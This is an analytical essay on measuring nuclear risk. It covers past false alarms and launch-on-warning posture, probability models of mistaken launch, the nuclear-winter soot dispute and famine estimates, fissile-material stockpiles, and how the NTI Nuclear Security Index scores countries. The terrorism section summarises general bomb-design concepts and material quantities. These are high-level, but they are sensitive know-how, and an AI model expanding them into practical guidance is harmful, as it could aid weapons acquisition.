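A crisis can also lower the standard of evidence for concluding that an attack is under way. According to the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about enemy intentions, and positive indications from any two were enough for high confidence. If intelligence already pointed to war, one faulty sensor could supply the second indication. Officers might also treat a sensor failure as evidence of attack, since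 saboteurs could have caused it.

### What happened in the known false alarms

From 1977 to 1983, US officers held 999 Missile Display Conferences, the first stage of checking a warning, according to the data that Barrett and colleagues used. Six false warnings went on to a Threat Assessment Conference, and none reached a Missile Attack Conference.

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers showed a large Soviet attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the system sent the simulated attack to command posts across the country. Radar sites detected no missiles, and officers were sceptical because tension with the Soviet Union was low. A memorandum to President Carter, published by the National Security Archive, defended the automatic transmission as proper and part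 of the system's design.

*How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* (Wright, 2016) describes a computer chip failure in June 1980. The fault produced one false warning of a missile attack on 3 June and another three days later. Displays suddenly showed large numbers of missiles, such as 200 or 2,000, and command centres saw different things at different times, according to a briefing released by the National Security Archive. During the second warning, some bomber crews started their engines, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). Commanders then changed the procedures so that bomber forces would wait for better evidence before responding.

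Contemporary documents record these two cases unusually well, but one famous detail is doubtful. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* recounts that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, with a warning in November 1979, and that Brzezinski was about to call the president when it proved false. Notes declassified later suggest that Brzezinski may have confused two alarms.

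Evidence on the Soviet and Russian cases comes more from later recollections. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported US missile launches, apparently because it mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket exhaust. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false, and radars did not confirm an attack. US-Soviet relations were very tense because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner weeks earlier. Barrett and colleagues treat the event as roughly equivalent to a Threat Assessment Conference that went no further.

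In January 1995 Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a missile from a US submarine. President Boris Yeltsin decided not to respond. Barrett and colleagues know of no other case in which a warning led a US or Russian leader to consider an immediate nuclear launch.

Experts disagree about how close any of these events came to war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) states that Russia nearly launched in 1995, but it also cites one study that found many close calls and another that found none since the Second World War. Warning systems have failed in unexpected ways, and people have so far caught the errors. How often they would do so with less time or in a worse crisis can't be inferred from this record.

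### How posture changes risk in a fixed arsenal

A simple model separates the danger of a mistaken launch into two parts:

annual risk ≈ F × P

F is the number of serious false alarms a year, and P is the chance that any given alarm leads to a launch. The approximation works when the result is small. The values of F and P below are illustrative.

| Situation | Total warheads | F | P | Annual risk |
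|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12,187 | 0.10 | 1% | 0.10% |
| Leaders have more time to check warnings | 12,187 | 0.10 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Another state adopts launch on warning | 12,187 | 0.15 | 1% | 0.15% |
| A year of severe crisis | 12,187 | 0.20 | 5% | 1.00% |
| States dismantle all retired warheads | 9,745 | 0.10 | 1% | 0.10% |

The risk varies by a factor of 50 across the first four rows, although the number of warheads stays the same. In the last row, the number of warheads falls by a fifth but the risk doesn't change.

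Warhead numbers can still affect the chance of nuclear war. A missile with ten warheads is a greater threat to enemy silos and a more tempting target than a missile with one. Leaders who expect to lose such missiles have more reason to fire early. The United States now puts one warhead on each of its 400 silo-based missiles, but has another 400 warheads in storage for them. Since New START lapsed, no treaty has prevented it from loading those spares. That would add 400 deployed warheads without changing the total.

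### Published estimates of the probability

Barrett and colleagues built a more detailed version of this model for the United States and Russia using a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to an accident. The tree doesn't include the number of warheads. In it, a mistaken launch requires a false alarm, a failure to identify it in time, and a leader who decides to fire.

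The model uses false-alarm rates from the 1977–83 data and an assumed most likely rate of about one severe crisis every 50 years. Running it 10,000 times with different plausible inputs produced estimates of the annual probability of a mistaken launch.

| Assumption | Median | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm periods or crises | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02–7% |
| Leaders would launch only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001–5% |

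The top of the first range is 350 times the bottom. One reason is the lack of evidence on how leaders respond to a convincing false alarm. Barrett and colleagues started by treating every probability of launch from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updated it for alarms that didn't lead to one. After *n* such alarms, the average estimate under this method is

1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

If the 1995 incident is the only relevant case, the result is one in three. That figure comes more from the starting assumption than from evidence about leaders. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their method is better at producing ranges than best estimates.

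Under the same method, halving the false-alarm rate reduces the estimated risk by less than half. Fewer past false alarms mean less evidence that officers catch them, so the estimated chance that the next one reaches the president is higher.

No such war has happened since 1975, when the period that Barrett and colleagues considered begins. By the 3/*n* bound, that excludes only annual risks above about 6%, which is well above their averages. Some errors could also cancel out, since they think they probably overestimated the chance of a crisis but left out many ways in which the system could fail.

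An earlier model by Martin Hellman covers a crisis like the one over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Baum and colleagues describe it as a chain of four steps. Hellman assumed 0.06 triggering events a year and a one-in-three chance that each becomes a major crisis. He then gave a range of 10 to 50% both for the chance that a crisis leads to nuclear use and for the chance that such use grows into full-scale war. Multiplying the four numbers gives

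low: 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.02% a year

high: 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.5% a year

The 25-fold difference comes entirely from the last two steps, for which there is no historical record.

Baum and colleagues extended the approach to 14 routes to nuclear war, including deliberate first strikes as well as mistaken retaliation. They also compiled 60 historical incidents, one of which was the Second World War. They declined to estimate a probability because it would require too much guesswork. Conflicting accounts of the same incident add to the difficulty. In some versions of a 1962 submarine encounter, a Soviet officer, Vasili Arkhipov, stopped his commander from firing a nuclear torpedo, while in others the commander never came close to firing it.

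The National Academies committee found it unclear whether the overall danger was rising or falling. It concluded that comparing the risks of different options may be more useful to decision-makers than estimating an absolute risk. The committee's 2024 follow-up named a change in the readiness of nuclear forces as one decision that such a comparison could inform.

In Barrett and colleagues' model, the median annual risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, because leaders would have more time. It would fall to 0.5% if both kept their forces at lower alert half the time. These estimates share many uncertain inputs, so the differences between them are probably more reliable than the absolute figures. But the model doesn't include every new danger the changes might create.

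### The dispute over lowering alert levels

Lowering alert means making weapons slower to launch, for example by storing warheads away from their missiles. Supporters argue that this would give leaders time to discover a mistake. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) points out that nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

Opponents of lowering alert levels fear that countries would race to restore them in a crisis. If two countries had stored their warheads separately from their missiles, each might see the other putting them back and suspect an attack. The side that finished first would have a brief advantage and a reason to use it. The Obama administration cited this risk in its 2010 review of nuclear policy as a reason to keep existing alert levels, according to Kristensen and McKinzie.

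Kristensen and McKinzie call the argument a "straw man". US and Russian plans already involve sending more submarines to sea and raising readiness in a crisis, which could provoke the same fears. In *New Report*, Kristensen also quotes their view that a three-month race is much better than a three-hour one. According to Common Dreams (2015), retired US and Russian generals went further, arguing that giving up launch on warning needn't cause a race at all, because both countries have forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate.

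That argument is strongest for submarines at sea, which are hard to find. Kristensen and McKinzie cite a US Defense Department report concluding that even a Russian strike aimed at the US leadership could not prevent retaliation. But opponents want alert forces both to retaliate and to destroy enemy forces quickly if deterrence fails, and a surviving submarine fleet only partly meets that second aim. The two sides therefore disagree about what nuclear weapons are for as well as about the risk of accidents.

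Past reductions offer some support for lowering alert. The United States took its bombers off alert in 1991. NATO lengthened the notice for its nuclear-capable aircraft from minutes to weeks in 1995, and then to months in 2002. Britain lengthened the notice to fire for its patrolling submarine from minutes to days. Kristensen and McKinzie found that none of these steps was destabilising. However, East–West relations were much better at the time, and both superpowers kept other missiles on alert. The record is therefore weaker evidence about what would happen if they lowered alert across all their forces and then entered a severe crisis.

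Verification creates another problem. In 1999 a senior Pentagon official, Ted Warner, told Congress that inspectors could not verify many of the proposed measures, and that those they could verify, such as removing warheads, could set off a dangerous race. The analyst Pavel Podvig proposed to avoid this by having each country lower and restore its alert level secretly, so that an attacker could never know when the other side was vulnerable. Barrett and colleagues warn that the plan would become dangerous if one country learned to detect the changes before the other did.

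Whether lower alert reduces the overall risk of nuclear war depends heavily on the danger in calm periods, as a rough calculation shows. The averages in Barrett and colleagues' model imply that mistaken launches in calm periods add about 1 percentage point to annual risk, and that a crisis begins in about 2.7% of years. If lower alert eliminated the calm-period risk but made each crisis more likely to end in nuclear war, the chance of war per crisis would have to rise by about 37 percentage points to cancel the benefit (1% ÷ 2.7%). If the calm-period risk were only 0.05% a year, a rise of about 2 points would cancel it.

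The case for lowering alert levels is therefore strong if leaders might believe a false alarm on an ordinary day. If they would dismiss it, the case is weaker, unless lower alert also prevents mistakes during crises.

### New deployments and what outsiders can see

China and India have traditionally kept their warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China may now have deployed about 34 warheads, up from 24 a year earlier. They also estimate that India may occasionally deploy about 12 on one submarine, up from none in their previous estimate. Both figures are highly uncertain. Together, these warheads make up about 0.4% of the world total, and moving a warhead from storage to a missile doesn't change that total.

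China also appears to be developing the ability to launch on warning, with at least three warning satellites and large ground radars. It still says it would never use nuclear weapons first. If its missiles become harder to destroy in a surprise attack, its leaders may feel less pressure to act early in a crisis. But a third country able to launch on warning would add another place where a false alarm could start a war.

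Time could be even shorter between India and Pakistan because they share a border. In March 2022 a malfunction during maintenance sent an Indian missile into Pakistan, according to the National Academies. Pakistan is thought to keep all its warheads in storage, which should make a rapid mistaken response less likely.

Commercial satellite images show some of the equipment and construction behind these postures, including new silos, submarines in port and building work at bases, but they can't show whether a closed silo contains a nuclear warhead. US officials say China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos, but there is no public evidence that any of them are nuclear-armed. Belarus claims to host dozens of Russian nuclear weapons, and images of a depot there show new fences and other security upgrades but no warheads.

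Governments face a similar problem during an attack. Five nuclear-armed states have missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so a country under fire may not know which kind is coming. Russia has used one of these missiles, the Oreshnik, with conventional warheads against Ukraine.

Official promises can also be misleading. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to aim their missiles at the open ocean in normal times, but alert levels didn't change and crews could restore the original targets within minutes.

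The least visible part of posture is how people would respond to a warning. Barrett and colleagues suggest that planners may deliberately keep rivals unsure whether the planners' own side would launch before an attack lands. Command systems are secret too. Kristensen and Korda report that artificial intelligence now helps operate many of them, and that analysts assume it mainly does support work such as predicting maintenance needs.

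NORAD has not released false-alarm figures since the mid-1980s, so outsiders have no current data for F. P depends on how a leader would act in a situation that only Yeltsin is known to have faced.

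## Warhead totals and the damage a nuclear war would do

The number of warheads is a poor guide to whether a nuclear war will start. It does limit how destructive a war could be, but that limit is very high. In one prominent set of estimates, a war using 250 warheads, about 2% of the world total, causes 0.9 to 2.1 billion deaths from famine, depending on how powerful the weapons are. Those estimates rely on a disputed claim about how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere.

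### From burning cities to failed harvests

Nuclear explosions kill people directly through blast, burns and radiation. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a summary of a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, estimates that explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people. Environmental change and social breakdown could kill ten times as many, but those deaths are much harder to predict.

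Most of the environmental danger comes from nuclear winter, a long period of cold and darkness caused by smoke. The heat and blast damage from a nuclear explosion start fires over a wide area. If there is enough fuel, the fires can merge into a firestorm, a single mass fire with a powerful rising column of smoke. Soot in the smoke absorbs sunlight.

The higher the soot rises, the longer it stays in the air. Near the ground, rain removes most of it within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, it can stay for years. Sunlight heats the soot and the surrounding air, which lifts the soot further, and winds spread it around the world. Less sunlight then reaches the ground, the land cools, rainfall declines and crops fail to ripen.

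In 2022 Lili Xia of Rutgers University and co-authors estimated how six nuclear wars, each putting an assumed amount of soot into the stratosphere, would affect the food supply. They used a climate model to calculate changes in temperature, rain and sunlight, and fed these into crop and fishery models. Average temperatures over cropland fell by as much as 1.5 °C in the mildest case and 14.8 °C in the worst. For comparison, the global average temperature in the last ice age was about 5 °C lower than it is now. Calories from the main crops fell by 7% with 5 million tonnes of soot, by up to 50% with 47 million, and by about 90% with 150 million.

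The first five rows of the table cover wars between India and Pakistan. The last row covers a war in which weapons hit the United States, Russia, China and several of their allies and neighbours. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield, or explosive power, of about 15 kilotons. The last two columns divide the famine deaths by the number of weapons and by the amount of soot.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths (millions) | Famine deaths (millions) | Famine deaths per weapon (millions) | Famine deaths per million tonnes of soot (millions) |
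|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 | 255 | 2.6 | 51 |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 | 926 | 3.7 | 58 |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 | 1,426 | 5.7 | 53 |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 | 2,081 | 8.3 | 56 |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 | 2,512 | 5.0 | 53 |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 | 5,341 | 1.2 | 36 |

### Why deaths don't rise in proportion to warheads

Three of these wars use 250 weapons, but famine deaths more than double from the war with the least powerful weapons to the one with the most powerful. Kemp and colleagues define a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of humanity, which is about 1.7 billion deaths in the population of 6.7 billion that Xia and co-authors used. The wars with 250 weapons fall on both sides of that threshold.

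Each additional weapon adds fewer famine deaths. Doubling the number of 100-kiloton weapons from 250 to 500 raises famine deaths by only 21%, and increasing it almost ninefold, from 500 to 4,400, roughly doubles them.

Famine deaths track the amount of soot much more closely than the number of weapons. In wars that produce up to 47 million tonnes of soot, between 51 and 58 million people die per million tonnes. The largest war produces less than a quarter as much soot per weapon as the war with 250 weapons of 100 kilotons, presumably because attackers run out of densely built targets. Extra soot also does less harm once the sky is already dark and most people have no food, as in the largest war, where 80% of the population starves.

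These estimates depend on politics as well as physics. Xia and co-authors assumed that countries stop trading food and use up their stores in the first year. Each country then gives as many people as it can a minimum ration and the rest nothing. The table also assumes that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. In the mildest war, this change would leave the world with 13.5% more food calories than it had in 2010. The 255 million deaths in that war therefore reflect the end of trade more than a global shortage.

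Cooperation could make an even larger difference after a bigger war. The table shows 2.5 billion famine deaths from a war that produces 47 million tonnes of soot. Yet there would be enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world. That is very unlikely, given that more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020 despite a global surplus. Still, the same number of warheads, and even the same amount of soot, could lead to very different death tolls depending on how people used and shared the remaining food.

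The study also leaves out changes that could raise or lower its numbers. Farmers might switch to hardier crops, and people might eat seaweed or other emergency foods, but farms could also run short of fuel and fertiliser. NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* argues that even a limited exchange could cause failures in food, water, power and finance far from any explosion.

The damage also depends on location. In the 500-weapon war between India and Pakistan, food supplies fall by 89% in Russia and 79% in the United States but by only 18% in India, not counting direct destruction there. Crops at high latitudes are more vulnerable to cooling because they already grow near the coldest temperatures they can tolerate. The ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, may be most vulnerable to wars in the tropics. *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause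 Greater Ozone Depletion* (Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which a small tropical war destroyed more ozone than a large war farther north.

### The dispute over soot

Xia and co-authors took the amount of soot in the stratosphere as a starting point, and most of their critics dispute that number. It is the product of several uncertain quantities:

soot = fires × area burned × fuel per unit of area × share that becomes soot × share that reaches the stratosphere

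Suppose 100 explosions each burn 13 square kilometres, roughly the area that burned in Hiroshima, with 200,000 tonnes of fuel per square kilometre. If 2% of the fuel becomes soot, the fires produce 5.2 million tonnes of it. If 80% of the soot reaches the stratosphere, that is about 4.2 million tonnes, close to the mildest case in the table. If only 5% does, it is 0.26 million tonnes. These values are illustrative, but changing this one input can change the predicted outcome from a global food crisis to a much smaller disturbance.

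In 2018 Jon Reisner and co-authors at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled the fires from 100 Hiroshima-sized explosions. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the 5 million that earlier studies had assumed. But the vast majority of it never rose above about 12 kilometres, so rain would soon have removed it. When the team put 5 million tonnes directly into the upper atmosphere, their climate model gave results similar to those of the earlier studies. Reisner's team and the earlier researchers therefore disagreed mainly about how much soot would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere for long.

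Alan Robock, Toon and a colleague replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled an area with too little fuel for a firestorm and had stopped the simulation too early. Fuel matters to this argument because a denser city produces more smoke and a hotter fire, which lifts the smoke higher. The Los Alamos team reran its model with more fuel and stood by its conclusion.

Researchers also disagree about the effect of moisture. Tarshish and Romps (2022), in *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*, found that a fire's own heat isn't enough to carry smoke to the stratosphere. The plume also needs the heat released when water vapour condenses into cloud, so a model that leaves this out will underestimate how high the smoke rises. But clouds also produce rain, which washes out soot, and nobody knows how much soot would remain in the plume as it rose.

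Past fires provide only partial tests of how smoke from burning cities would affect the climate. In 1991 Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait, and the astronomer Carl Sagan warned that the smoke could disrupt Asian monsoons. According to Андреев (2026), in *Опасения подтверждаются". Два слова в старом бортжурнале напугали ученых*, the smoke blocked 75 to 80% of sunlight locally but stayed below about 6 kilometres and soon dispersed. Sagan's prediction failed, although scattered oil wells are a poor model for a burning city.

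Hiroshima is a better comparison. At 10:52, 97 minutes after the *Enola Gay* dropped the bomb, its navigator wrote "Cloud Gone" in a log that the Nuclear Museum has transcribed. The plane was 368 miles away, far enough for the curve of the Earth to hide anything low. Researchers used the entry to calculate that the smoke had risen more than 11 kilometres, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Cloud gone’* (2026). This is evidence that a city fire can send smoke very high, but it doesn't show how much soot was in the smoke, and the stratosphere over Japan usually begins a few kilometres higher in summer. Nagasaki, bombed three days later, had no firestorm.

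Scientists tested the next step in the models behind nuclear winter studies using smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017, and found that sunlight did lift the smoke further into the stratosphere, Eos reported. Those fires sent up at most about 0.02 million tonnes of soot, 250 times less than the mildest case in the table. The evidence that sunlight lifts soot is good, but only for soot that has already risen most of the way.

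The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), requested by Congress, reviewed existing research without doing its own modelling and didn't decide between the two sides. It identified fires and emissions, along with how societies would respond, as among the weakest parts of the analysis. Past urban fires may be a misleading guide because cities now contain different materials, and researchers know little about how rubble burns. The committee recommended comparing several models under the same conditions in four scenarios, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It also advised researchers not to assume that a country would fire its whole arsenal, since it would more likely fire about half.

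The table's figures also depend on how many weapons each scenario involves and where they are aimed. India and Pakistan have only about 350 warheads between them, so they could not currently fight the 500-weapon war. Weapons aimed at missile silos or remote bases would burn far less fuel than weapons aimed at cities.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, attributes much of the disagreement to institutions. University scientists generally expect severe cooling, while scientists at weapons laboratories, whose employers benefit from a strong nuclear posture, generally doubt it. This split is a reason to want independent tests, but it doesn't show which model is right. It also isn't perfect, since researchers at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, have simulated a full firestorm that lofts soot, although they assumed that the firestorm would form.

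Better data may take time. According to Toon's lecture summary, nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings for this purpose, and no US agency has set up a research programme. A UN panel of 21 experts is due to report in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. It will be the first such UN study since 1988. New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact* reports that the members include a Los Alamos atmospheric scientist.

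### A limit based on consequences

In *Toward Accountable Nuclear Deterrents* (Carnegie Endowment, 2020), the nuclear policy analyst George Perkovich proposed that governments judge arsenals by asking "How much is too much?" as well as the usual question of how many weapons are enough to deter an enemy.

Perkovich wanted nuclear-armed states to commission studies of plausible wars that vary the number, yield and targets of the weapons, and to publish at least part of the results. A state would find it harder to justify its arsenal if several studies found that the arsenal and its war plans would probably cause famine in countries outside the war, and would have a stronger case for keeping it if they found little danger. He also wanted governments to explain how their plans comply with the laws of war.

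Franklin Miller, a longtime US nuclear official, objected that nobody has defined the numbers, yields and targets that would cause nuclear winter. He also feared that a rival such as President Putin could exploit American concern about the climate, leaving the United States deterred by its own weapons. Linton Brooks, a former arms negotiator, believed that nuclear winter was real but made little difference to policy, because nuclear war would be horrible anyway. Supporters of abolition may object that a limit accepts nuclear deterrence. Perkovich replied that disarmament would take decades, and that even a militarily successful attack could cause hunger in the country that launched it.

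Governments can compare two war plans without a precise threshold, though Miller was right that none exists. But a limit on numbers alone would not achieve much in practice. Perkovich cited a suggestion by Robock and Toon that the United States and Russia keep about 200 weapons each and stop targeting cities and industrial areas. Together they would still have 400, more than the 250 that cause up to 2.1 billion famine deaths in the table. Most of the protection would have to come from the promise about targets, which inspectors couldn't verify.

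### Where the total is informative

If Xia and co-authors are roughly right about soot, the warhead total is a poor guide to whether a global catastrophe is possible until it falls to a few hundred. Their largest war uses 4,400 weapons, so governments could dismantle more than 7,700 of today's 12,187 without ruling out a war of that size. A 90% cut would leave about 1,200, more than twice the number used in their 500-weapon war. Between 500 and 4,400 weapons, the total still affects the worst case, which grows from 2.5 to 5.3 billion famine deaths. Below about 100, the total may start to tightly limit the climate damage, although even a few weapons could kill millions of people directly.

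If the Los Alamos team is right, direct deaths make up more of the harm, and the warhead total remains informative into the thousands. In the table, direct deaths rise from 27 million with 100 weapons to 360 million with 4,400. They also depend on yield, ranging from 52 to 127 million in the three wars with 250 weapons. But 360 million is about 5% of the population in the study, far short of a quarter. Whether such a war became a global catastrophe would then depend mainly on how well trade, medicine and government held up among the survivors.

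## Fissile material stockpiles and the NTI Index as measures of nuclear terrorism risk

Unlike a nuclear-armed state, a terrorist group would have to steal a bomb or build one, and building one requires weapons-usable material (highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium). Analysts usually track this risk by the tonnes of such material in the world and by the scores that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gives countries for protecting it.

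### Why material is the main barrier

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction. Uranium counts as highly enriched once that share reaches 20%, and weapons typically use about 90%. Enriching it that far usually takes an industrial plant with thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and operators have to extract it chemically from intensely radioactive spent fuel. Governments have spent years and billions of dollars on these steps. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists and looked for uranium in Australia, but never came close to building a bomb.

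A group that already had enough highly enriched uranium would face a simpler problem. In the gun-type design, an explosive charge fires one piece of uranium into another. The Hiroshima bomb worked this way with about 64 kilograms of uranium, and its designers were confident enough to use it without a full test. Plutonium gives off too many stray neutrons for a gun-type bomb, so it needs implosion, in which explosives squeeze the metal evenly from all sides. An implosion bomb is much harder to build.

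### What tonnage shows

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material needed for a nuclear explosive. According to NTI, the agency's figures are 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. The stockpile figures in the table are rounded estimates from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of analysts.

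| Material | World stock (tonnes) | One significant quantity | Share of the stock | Significant quantities in the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium | 1,240 | 25 kg | 0.002% | 50,000 |
| Separated plutonium | 565 | 8 kg | 0.0014% | 71,000 |

If governments eliminated 99% of both stocks, enough would remain for about 1,200 bombs. The panel's estimate of Russia's uranium has a margin of error of about 120 tonnes in either direction, which is 4,800 significant quantities.

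Tonnage therefore fails the causal test, because a large change in the total can leave the chance of theft almost the same. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of uranium from dismantled weapons, enough for 20,000 bombs, into reactor fuel. But the known thefts of the 1990s came mainly from laboratories, fuel plants and naval depots, which held far smaller amounts.

Removing a country's last weapons-usable material reduces the risk of nuclear terrorism more per kilogram than other reductions do. If a country gives up its only 30 kilograms, the world total falls by about 0.002%, but thieves can no longer get enough material for a bomb there. The number of countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material fell from 32 in 2012 to 22 in 2018, according to Economist Impact (2023), which compiled NTI's scores. Ukraine was one of the countries that gave up all or most of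 their material, years before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

A count of countries or sites is therefore a better proxy for nuclear terrorism risk than total tonnage, although it does not measure how well each site is guarded. The count can also move in a different direction from the total. NTI (2026) finds that stocks of highly enriched uranium are growing in several countries while the world total slowly shrinks, and that countries that reprocess spent fuel are rapidly accumulating plutonium.

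### How NTI scores countries

NTI has published its Nuclear Security Index since 2012. The 2026 edition has three rankings. The first ranks the 22 countries with a kilogram or more of weapons-usable material on how well they protect it from theft. The second covers 154 countries and areas with less than a kilogram or none, which smugglers could use as transit routes or safe havens. The third covers 48 countries and areas with facilities, such as power reactors, where sabotage could release dangerous radiation.

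Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine up to five categories. An international panel of experts advised on the weights below, which are for the 2023 theft ranking of 22 countries.

| Category | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities and sites | 19% | Amount of material, number of sites, transport, whether stocks are growing |
| Security and control measures | 27% | Guards and barriers, accounting, insider threats, cybersecurity |
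| Global norms | 19% | Treaties, voluntary commitments, published reports |
| Domestic commitments and capacity | 19% | National laws and an independent regulator |
| Risk environment | 16% | Political stability, corruption, conflict, terrorist groups |

Researchers score the NTI Index using public sources such as laws, official reports and news stories. They frame many items as yes-or-no questions so that another team would probably give the same score. Governments can then comment on the draft results, and 26 of the 49 that Economist Impact contacted in 2023 did so.

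NTI revises the questions for each edition, then rescores earlier editions under the new rules. In 2026 it added questions about reprocessing and substantially revised those on cybersecurity. Rescoring makes trends comparable within an edition, but a country's published score for 2020 can differ between the 2020 and 2023 editions. Differences between scores in the original reports may therefore reflect changes in method rather than security.

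The choice of weights also affects a country's rank. The United States came 13th in the first edition but would have come second if not for its large number of sites, according to Security Magazine. Both rankings are defensible, because more sites give thieves more targets, but a government with a big arsenal can't quickly get rid of its sites.

### The record US decline

The 2026 edition reports what NTI calls a dramatic deterioration in Russia and the United States, which together hold 79% of the world's weapons-usable material. Russia's score fell mostly because it suspended important international cooperation and produced more material. The US score fell more than any country's ever had between two editions. The United States had also suspended cooperation, but its score fell mainly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear plants, had become less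 independent.

*How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) describes how President Trump fired a Democratic commissioner, moved some of the NRC's authority to the Department of Energy and required the White House to review all the agency's draft rules.

The weights help explain why this had such a large effect. In the 2023 framework an independent regulator is a single yes-or-no item. It makes up 41% of a category that is worth 19% of the theft score:

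0.41 × 19 ≈ 7.8 points

The next table applies the same calculation to other items. NTI changed parts of the framework in 2026, so the current values may differ.

| Item in the 2023 theft ranking | Most points it can add |
|---|---|
| Independent regulator | 7.8 |
| Quantity of material | 7.2 |
| All on-site physical protection | 5.4 |
| Number of sites | 2.7 |
| Tests and assessments of on-site security | 2.2 |
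| Cybersecurity assessments | 1.1 |
| Rule that staff report suspicious behaviour | 0.4 |

Under these weights, losing its independent regulator lowers a country's score more than abolishing every rule on physical protection at its sites. The regulator is worth even more in the sabotage ranking, almost 10 points. For comparison, NTI treated a 2.5-point fall in the median score of countries with material as a major finding in 2023, because the median had never fallen before.

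The US decline therefore shows that the score responds strongly to changes in institutions, but it is much weaker evidence that US bomb material has become easier to steal. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* covers commercial plants and the fuel facilities that handle the most sensitive material. Most US weapons-usable material belongs to the military programme and is held at sites the NRC doesn't regulate.

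Regulatory independence could still affect security later. In spring 2026 the NRC voted to phase out the mock commando attacks it had led at reactors since 1991, according to The Financial Express' *US nuclear power regulator phases out agency-led commando drills at plants*. Each operating reactor faced one every three years, and they were one of the few direct tests of whether guards could stop an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) links the decision to growing White House interference. The group campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, and the timing alone doesn't prove the link.

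### Rules, performance and secrecy

Economist Impact acknowledges that it cannot assess individual sites, because details such as wall thickness and surveillance systems are secret. It assumes that a country with good laws is more likely to have good security at each facility. This is generally reasonable, but the exceptions can be serious. In July 2012, a few months after the index's first edition, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee. They reached the wall of the building that stores much of the US supply of highly enriched uranium. The site had cameras and armed guards, but some of the cameras had been broken for months.

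A national score can also hide the weakest site. Suppose a country has 20 sites. Nineteen of them each have a 0.01% chance of a theft in a given year, and one has a 2% chance. When the chances are this small, the risk for the country is close to their sum:

19 × 0.01% + 2% ≈ 2.2%

If the government halves the danger at all 19 good sites, the total falls only to about 2.1%, whereas halving the danger at the bad site cuts the total to about 1.2%. The country's rules could be the same in both cases.

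The 2026 results are most useful where they identify a specific missing rule. According to NTI (2026), only 26 of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities require employees to report suspicious behaviour, and only 12 require annual cybersecurity assessments. Guards hold joint exercises with outside forces such as the police in 33, but annually in only 21, and no country has added a requirement for these exercises since 2023.

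The reporting gap seems especially important because insiders have played a role in nearly all documented cases of nuclear theft or sabotage. In 2014 somebody with inside access damaged the Doel nuclear plant in Belgium, shutting down a reactor and costing about €30 million. Investigators spent seven years on the case without finding enough evidence to charge anyone. Yet under the 2023 weights, requiring staff to report suspicious colleagues adds less than half a point to the total score, so the total is a poor guide to this weakness.

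Economist Impact offers some statistical evidence for the index. Among countries with weapons-usable material, the 2023 theft scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the World Bank's measure of regulatory quality, 0.87 with an index of peacefulness and 0.76 with income per person. These correlations may mean that well-governed countries protect their material better. But regulatory quality alone accounts for about 79% of the variation in scores (0.89²), so the index may add little to a general ranking of governments. Part of the overlap is built into the index, because its risk category consists of political stability, corruption and conflict.

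The index's reliance on public documents is also disputed, because they make it hard to distinguish weak rules from strong ones that a government keeps secret, and some secrecy is itself a form of protection. India publishes less about its nuclear security than most Western countries do, and in the 2014 edition it ranked 23rd of 25, one place below Pakistan. This helps explain why the Indian analysts Sastry and Nayan are among the index's critics.

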